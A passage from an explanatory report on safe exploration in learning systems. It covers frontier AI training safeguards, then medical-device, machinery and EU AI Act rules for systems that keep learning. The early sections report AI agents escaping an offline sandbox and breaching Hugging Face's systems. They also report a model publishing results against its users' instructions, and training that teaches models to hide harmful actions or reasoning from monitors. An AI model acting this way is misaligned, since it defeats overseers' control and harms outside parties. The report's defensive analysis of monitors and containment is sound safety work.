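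Instructions can also conflict. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that followed a benchmark's instructions to publish its results on a public site, although its users had told it to post them only internally. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but the disclosure couldn't be undone because other people had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

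OpenAI also found that a sequence of steps can produce a result nobody would have approved, even when each step looks acceptable on its own. The cost of an action $a_t$ then depends on the agent's whole history $h_t$ up to step $t$, so it has the form $c(h_t,a_t)$. The constrained methods described earlier sometimes add a running total to the state for a similar reason, but here the history may be days of text and commands that another model has to interpret. A filter that examines one action at a time would miss such a sequence, so OpenAI added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence.

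### Training against a monitor

In the CBF-RL experiment, the robot could lower its penalty only by requesting safer movements, because the filter calculated danger from a measured distance. Monitors for agents, however, are usually learned classifiers, which make mistakes. If a model loses reward whenever the monitor flags its actions, training may favour actions that are just as harmful but harder to detect.

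If a grader rewards reasoning that looks harmless, the model may learn to write harmless reasoning regardless of what it does. Anthropic says it modified the monitor in its RL environments to avoid creating this incentive. For the same reason, OpenAI recommends that automated graders not see a model's written reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Anthropic found that errors in its software had caused a fraction of its runs to train on the reasoning.

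OpenAI recommends penalizing attempts to exploit the training environment. A penalty applies only after an attempt, so a separate safeguard has to keep the first attempt from reaching an outside system.

### Isolation in place of a simulator

Training an agent in an isolated environment keeps its exploration away from live systems, just as car makers use simulators to keep exploration off the road. OpenAI has built what it calls an "offline world", a large store of saved web pages that agents can search and browse without touching live sites. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the company considers the live internet unnecessary for training and most evaluation. Anthropic began restricting its newest models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI announced its policy in October, according to InfoCom.

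Simulating a website with saved pages is in one respect easier than simulating a patient or a tyre on a wet road, because a saved page can contain exactly the same text as the original. But nobody on a saved forum can answer a question, just as the other cars in a recorded traffic scene never react. An agent trained on saved pages may therefore not encounter a website that responds to it until after training.

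The more serious difference is that a simulated car can't drive out of its simulator, but an agent that is good at programming may find a way out of a sandbox, which runs on real computers. This happened on 20 September, when the model got out of an existing offline environment, according to OpenAI's statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). Training in isolation therefore still needs a hard constraint, but it replaces a vague limit on the agent's behaviour with a more precise one on the boundary, which has to hold at every step. The boundary also has to get stronger as models improve, whereas a fence around a robot arm doesn't need to get stronger just because the arm gets better at its task.

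During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out. They found previously unknown flaws, some of which let them reach the live internet, and OpenAI made repairs before resuming training. OpenAI says the agents found no route that was trivial to exploit while hiding from its monitors. The pilots who tried to break the X-62A's limits served a similar purpose, but agents can try far more combinations in the same time. Such a search still can't prove that no flaws remain, and a stronger model may find one that the test agents missed.

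### Time to intervene

If the boundary fails, a monitor and an off switch are the backup. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitor flagged the September incident within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. An agent that acts every five seconds takes 216 actions in those 18 minutes, and 1,000 such agents running in parallel take 216,000.

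Since then OpenAI has built a central control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of the command, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Each agent can take about seven actions in that time. A training run is easier to stop than an aircraft because it can halt at any moment without crashing, but stopping it doesn't undo what the agents have already changed elsewhere.

OpenAI also replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident with its new monitor. The monitor raised an alert about 30 minutes after the first violation, when the agents left their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems. That would have been early enough to prevent most of the harm. The test favoured the monitor, since OpenAI had strengthened its monitoring after studying that incident.

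Anthropic's monitor for its internal evaluations works more like a safety filter, blocking a suspicious action before it runs, ending the task and alerting a person. Anthropic has put a similar monitor in its higher-risk RL environments. Such filters can raise many false alarms. Suppose a run takes 10 million actions a day, ten of which are violations, and the monitor catches nine of those but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. It would raise about 10,000 false alarms a day and nine correct ones. People who see too many false alarms may stop taking alarms seriously. In its reviews of RL environments, Anthropic found that staff had dismissed some correct warnings as false, which left flawed environments in training for longer. OpenAI deals with false alarms by passing suspicious activity through increasingly thorough automated checks before alerting anyone.

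### Safety cases before a run continues

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The method comes from safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already extended it from deploying AI systems to developing them, which includes training.

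Before the incidents, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already required safeguards during development for some models, depending on how much damage they could do. A model with "High" capabilities needs safeguards before deployment, while one with "Critical" capabilities also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

OpenAI went further on 28 September, when it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any RL run on a frontier model (one of the most capable models). The accompanying guidelines, which cover only RL training, recommend checking the training tasks for flaws, attacking the sandbox to find gaps, keeping records that agents can't alter, and automatically pausing a run when a serious alert comes in.

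OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that safety cases were in use by 18 November. The company says it relies more heavily on sandboxes and monitoring during training because it can't yet be sure how a model will behave. This is sensible, and it matches the rule for physical systems that protection should not depend on what the learner has learned so far.

A safety case is still an argument rather than a proof. OpenAI calls the full standard an aspiration and doubts that it can be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI also conducts the review itself, with oversight from a committee of its foundation's board. The evidence behind a safety case can be weak, too. Anthropic admits that its audits before release gave no indication of misalignment as severe as its models showed in the summer's incidents, so a safety case built on those audits would probably have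 passed.

### What the precautions cost

OpenAI estimates that its monitors use about 20% as much computing power as the model activity they check, though this varies widely between tasks. It says the new security requirements brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The two training pauses lasted 25 days in total, although they didn't cover the same work. In August, OpenAI had yet to move many other tasks to more secure systems.

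Isolation also has drawbacks. An OpenAI security engineer explained in a post cited by InfoCom that thousands of researchers build and change the training environments, which need many kinds of tools and data. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that cutting data centres off from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them. He doubted that the gain in safety would justify the burden for a company that did it alone. OpenAI's offline world is less drastic because it cuts off the models during training, not the staff.

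Competition makes it harder for a laboratory to pause. OpenAI says it paused at a competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (1 December 2026). The same article reports that Anthropic has delayed pretraining new models by six weeks, a decision it describes as unrelated to any incident. Pretraining is the earlier stage in which a model learns from existing text without taking actions, so the delay does not by itself make exploration safer.

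## How regulation treats systems that keep learning in service

None of the rules described here bans a product from learning after it is sold. Most require the maker to show that a particular version is safe and to get later changes approved, which suits a frozen policy. A product that learns continuously soon differs from the tested version, so its maker needs approval for the way it changes. European machinery law comes closest to requiring safe exploration, because it sets limits on what a machine that keeps learning may do.

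### Change plans for medical devices

In the United States, a company that sells a medical device normally needs new permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, added in December 2022, lets the company make such a change without a new application if it follows a plan the FDA has already authorised. The FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), explains what the plan should contain.

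A plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the company intends to make. The modification protocol sets out how it will develop, test and release each one, including the results a change must achieve. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks.

One of the agency's hypothetical examples is software that warns intensive-care staff when a patient becomes unstable. Its maker plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms while keeping its sensitivity (the share of real emergencies it detects) within a set margin of the original. If the original detects 90% and the margin is 2 points, the 95% confidence interval for the new version's sensitivity must stay above 88%. A new version that also detects 90% passes in a test with 1,000 emergencies, where the interval goes down to 88.1%, but fails in a test with 500, where it goes down to 87.4%.

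The company must also follow the plan when retraining works better than expected. In the example, a retrained version can predict instability before it begins. The company can't advertise this without a new application, because the plan included no test for it. A change that departs from the plan generally makes the device "adulterated and misbranded" under the Act, and the agency can have it seized.

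The current edition of the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) keeps the three parts and, according to the device consultancy StarFish Medical, still covers software that updates itself.

### Whether continuous learning fits

The FDA guidance explicitly covers continuous learning and changes that differ from patient to patient. The plan has to state whether software or people will make each change, whether it will apply to every device or only some, and how often changes will happen. For automatic updates, the agency suggests "guardrails" that define how far they can go. It also advises companies to discuss such updates with the agency before submitting an application.

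Other recommendations are harder to reconcile with continuous learning. The agency wants a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. In all six of its worked examples, the manufacturer makes the change and tests it before release. The example closest to a learning controller is software that recommends ventilator settings. The manufacturer retrains it for particular hospitals, but a health worker still enters the settings.

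An insulin pump that updates its policy every night can't pass this kind of test on its wearer. If a policy causes one dangerous blood sugar low every 200 nights, measuring that rate in one person would take years on the same version, but the pump would replace that version the next evening.

The company could instead test the full range of settings the learning rule might produce. If the rule can adjust only three settings, each within a fixed range, the company can try all eight combinations of extreme values on virtual patients, along with many combinations in between. A neural network with 100,000 adjustable weights has far too many combinations to test, so its maker would have to rely on limits outside the network.

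### Insulin pumps that already adapt

In May 2023, the FDA cleared dosing software for the iLet insulin pump that adapts to its wearer for life. The clearance documents describe the software as adaptive control and don't mention reinforcement learning (FDA, 2023). Yet in December 2024, Healthcare Dive reported that medical devices using AI or machine learning were "locked", meaning that their algorithms couldn't change during use.

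The software needs only the wearer's weight to start. Every five minutes it calculates a dose from the latest glucose reading, and it continually adjusts its estimate of how much insulin the person needs. A program of this kind has the form

$$a_t=\pi(o_t,m_t),\qquad m_{t+1}=U(m_t,o_t,a_t)$$

where $o_t$ is the latest reading, $a_t$ the dose and $m_t$ what the program remembers about the wearer. The code for $\pi$ and $U$ never changes, so the program is locked in one sense, although two people with the same reading may get different doses.

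A reinforcement learning program has the same form if $m_t$ includes the weights of its neural network. Safety depends more on how much of the program's behaviour can change with $m_t$, and on whether the program deliberately varies doses to gain information, than on whether its maker calls it "adaptive" or "learning".

The iLet's dose limits don't adapt. Its background infusion can't exceed 11.5 units an hour, and an automatic correction based on a sensor reading can't exceed 3 units. The controller still has wide discretion within these limits, since 3 units would eventually lower the glucose of the small child in the earlier dosing example by 450 mg/dL.

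Beta Bionics, the maker, therefore had to show that the controller was safe while it adapted. It ran a 13-week randomised trial with 440 adults and children at 16 sites, and time with glucose below 54 mg/dL was a key secondary outcome. Testing the software as it adapted was more relevant than testing one frozen version, but the trial covered only about 110 person-years, including the comparison group. If the software caused a disaster once in 1,000 person-years, the trial would probably have missed it.

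The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) sets out the regulation for these devices, 21 CFR 862.1356. It requires clinical data, safe treatment when the connection to another device fails, and a record of every dosing command. The maker must also show that it has adequately controlled every hazard and validated every control "in the final device design". The regulation doesn't mention learning, but the final design of an adaptive controller has to include the rule by which it adapts. The FDA can also require data collection after sale to look for rare harms.

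A change plan is optional for these products. Medtronic's SmartGuard, another adaptive controller, got clearance with a plan in February 2026, according to FDA (2026) and the letter reproduced by Innolitics. Tandem's Control-IQ+ got clearance without one in April (FDA, 2026). The same month, the agency authorised a plan for the iLet pump, which the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) database lists separately from its dosing software. An authorised plan isn't evidence that a product learns while someone is wearing it, because a plan can also cover ordinary changes such as a new sensor model.

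### Machines whose safety functions learn

The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, specifically addresses machine learning in safety functions, which protect people, for example by stopping a machine's arm when someone comes too close. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six high-risk categories of product that an outside body must assess for compliance. One category is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The Parliament's fuller text specifies that another is machinery with such a system built in, if the system hasn't been sold separately.

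The table applies these categories to a robot that folds laundry and keeps learning in a customer's home.

| What keeps learning | What protects people | Outside assessment because of the learning |
|---|---|---|
| The folding policy | Fixed limits on speed and force | No |
| A person detector sold as a separate safety component | The detector's decision to stop the arm | Yes, for the detector |
| A person detector built into the robot | The detector's decision to stop the arm | Yes, for the robot |

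The regulation therefore gives makers a reason to keep the safety filter fixed and separate from the learner, as engineers already do with most of the robots described earlier. It is less clear how the categories apply to a detector trained once and then frozen. "Self-evolving" suggests a system that still changes, but a maker could reasonably expect a dispute over whether the term covers a frozen detector.

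The outside body can examine a representative design, the maker's whole quality system or a single machine. EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work, lists these procedures in Annexes VII, IX and X. If the body approves a representative design, every machine sold must match it. Detectors that learn in 1,000 homes will soon differ from one another, so the approved design would have to include the rule for learning and its limits.

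Further requirements apply to a learning machine even if its safety functions are fixed. The maker's risk assessment must cover how the machine will behave after sale, including its tasks and the space it moves in, according to *The new machinery regulation is published* by CEMA, the association of European farm-machinery makers. Section 1.2.1 of Annex III prohibits a self-evolving control system from making the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. It must also be possible to correct the machine at any time.

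The ban on leaving the defined space is a hard constraint that also covers exploratory actions. But a robot can stay within that space and still hit a person standing there, so other safety requirements have to cover that risk.

Customers who continue a robot's training may take on duties too. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that those who modify machinery will have to assess the risk. This could apply to a factory that retrains a purchased robot arm for a new task.

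Germany's statutory accident insurers (DGUV, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*) state that the regulation will apply from 20 January 2027, with no period in which makers can choose between it and the older Machinery Directive. Some early summaries may give slightly different dates because the EU miscalculated several and published a correction in July 2023 (IBF Solutions).

### Robots near people and cars on the road

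ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, gives more detail on contact with people. Its 2025 revision incorporated most of an earlier specification for robots that share a workspace with workers. A robot can either limit the force and pressure of any contact or keep far enough away to stop before a person reaches it.

For the second option, suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s while the arm moves towards the person at 1 m/s. If the system takes 0.2 seconds to react and the arm needs another 0.3 seconds to stop, the person covers 0.8 m and the arm 0.35 m. When the system detects the danger, they must be at least 1.15 m apart, plus a margin for sensor error. The calculation uses the arm's speed and stopping time, so the policy may explore freely as long as a separate system enforces the distance.

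Vehicle rules are written for software that comes in identifiable versions. UN Regulation No. 156 requires a manufacturer to determine whether an update affects any system covered by the vehicle's approval, and to go back to the approval authority if it does. If 1,000 cars each learned from their own trips, the manufacturer could have 1,000 versions to assess by the end of the first day. Collecting the cars' data, training one new policy and submitting that would be much easier.

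Testing permits instead concern who can take over. California issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and putting cars into public service. Only the first keeps a human backup in the car, as the Twizy experiment did.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, applies the idea of a change plan across sectors. Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system that keeps learning after sale doesn't need a new assessment for changes that its provider specified and documented at the initial assessment. Other substantial changes do require a new assessment.

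Article 15(4) adds a rule for feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs distort the data it later learns from. Suppose an insulin pump gives slightly too much insulin every evening, and the wearer has learned to eat a biscuit before bed to avoid low glucose. The pump records good glucose readings, so its algorithm treats the dose as correct, and the wearer's glucose falls too far on the first evening without a biscuit.

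The Act also sets conditions for testing unapproved systems in the real world. Article 60 covers the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as safety components in electricity supply. Among other things, it requires informed consent from participants, qualified supervision, and a way to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The last condition would allow a test in which engineers review a learner's proposed grid settings before using them. That condition would be difficult to meet if the learner switched power lines by itself, since engineers could not undo a blackout it caused. Medical devices have their own rules for clinical trials.

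### Getting approval for a pump that learns

Suppose a company wants US approval for an insulin pump that uses reinforcement learning to adapt to its wearer. The table shows what the company could set before approval, based on the FDA guidance and the rule for glycemic controllers. The values are invented.

| What the company fixes | Example |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Adults with type 1 diabetes, two named types of insulin |
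| What may change | The estimated fall in glucose per unit of insulin |
| Range | 30 to 50 mg/dL per unit, starting at 40 |
| Speed | One update a week, of at most 5% |
| Test for each update | No predicted reading below 70 when the pump replays the last 14 days in a simulation |
| If an update fails | The pump keeps its previous setting and records the failure |
| What never changes | Dose caps, low-glucose cut-off and alarms |

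At 5% a week, the estimate takes six updates to fall from 40 to 30, which gives the wearer's doctor time to notice a trend.

The range alone doesn't make the pump safe. Suppose the wearer's glucose falls by 50 mg/dL per unit, but the pump has wrongly learned a value of 30. To bring glucose from 240 to 120, it would give 4 units, and glucose would fall by 200 to 40. A dose cap kept outside the learner, as described earlier, would prevent this. A cap calculated from a fall of 50 per unit would allow at most 3.7 units, which would keep this wearer just above 54.

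The weekly test can also miss dangerous updates. If 10,000 pumps update once a week, they make 520,000 updates a year. Suppose one update in 10,000 is dangerous and the test catches 99% of those. There would be 52 dangerous updates a year, and about one every two years would get through. With nightly updates and the same error rates, nearly four a year would get through. Frequent updates therefore need a better test, or smaller steps that make any one bad update less harmful.

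Exploratory doses would need their own justification. The table covers only changes to the pump's settings, which the company could base on doses the pump would have given anyway. If the pump also gave an extra half unit now and then to see what happened, the company would have to describe this as part of how the device works and test it in a trial. The pump may learn less from ordinary doses, as Google found with its cooling records, but they are much easier to defend to a wearer.

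The company would then need a trial with the learning switched on, long enough for the settings to reach either edge of their range. With weekly steps of 5%, 13 weeks would be enough. The company would still learn little about wearers whose needs change over years, so it should expect to monitor its pumps after sale.

### Does approval push developers towards simulation?

If regulators approve fixed versions, a developer has a good reason to finish training the system before applying for approval. With a simulator or a set of records, the developer can produce a version, test it repeatedly and submit it. There is some direct evidence of this in medicine, where Moore and colleagues preferred a fixed policy for their sedation study partly because they expected it to pass ethics review more easily.

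The FDA's examples encourage the same approach, and favor recorded data over simulation. In most of them, the manufacturer gathers new data, retrains the model away from patients, then tests and releases it. The guidance also raises the question of whether data collection follows the rules for clinical investigations. A company that gave patients unusual doses to improve its data would probably have to run a formal study, whereas records of ordinary use are easier to obtain.

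Outside medicine, regulation is a weaker explanation. The developers of Apple's driving policy, the InnoCube satellite's controller and Meta's cooling system all had practical reasons to train in simulators, even without an approval process.

We can therefore only infer that approval of fixed versions drives the choice of method, based on one team's stated reason. The pressure also has limits, since the iLet's maker got approval for a pump that adapts every day, after restricting what the pump could do and testing it on people while it adapted.
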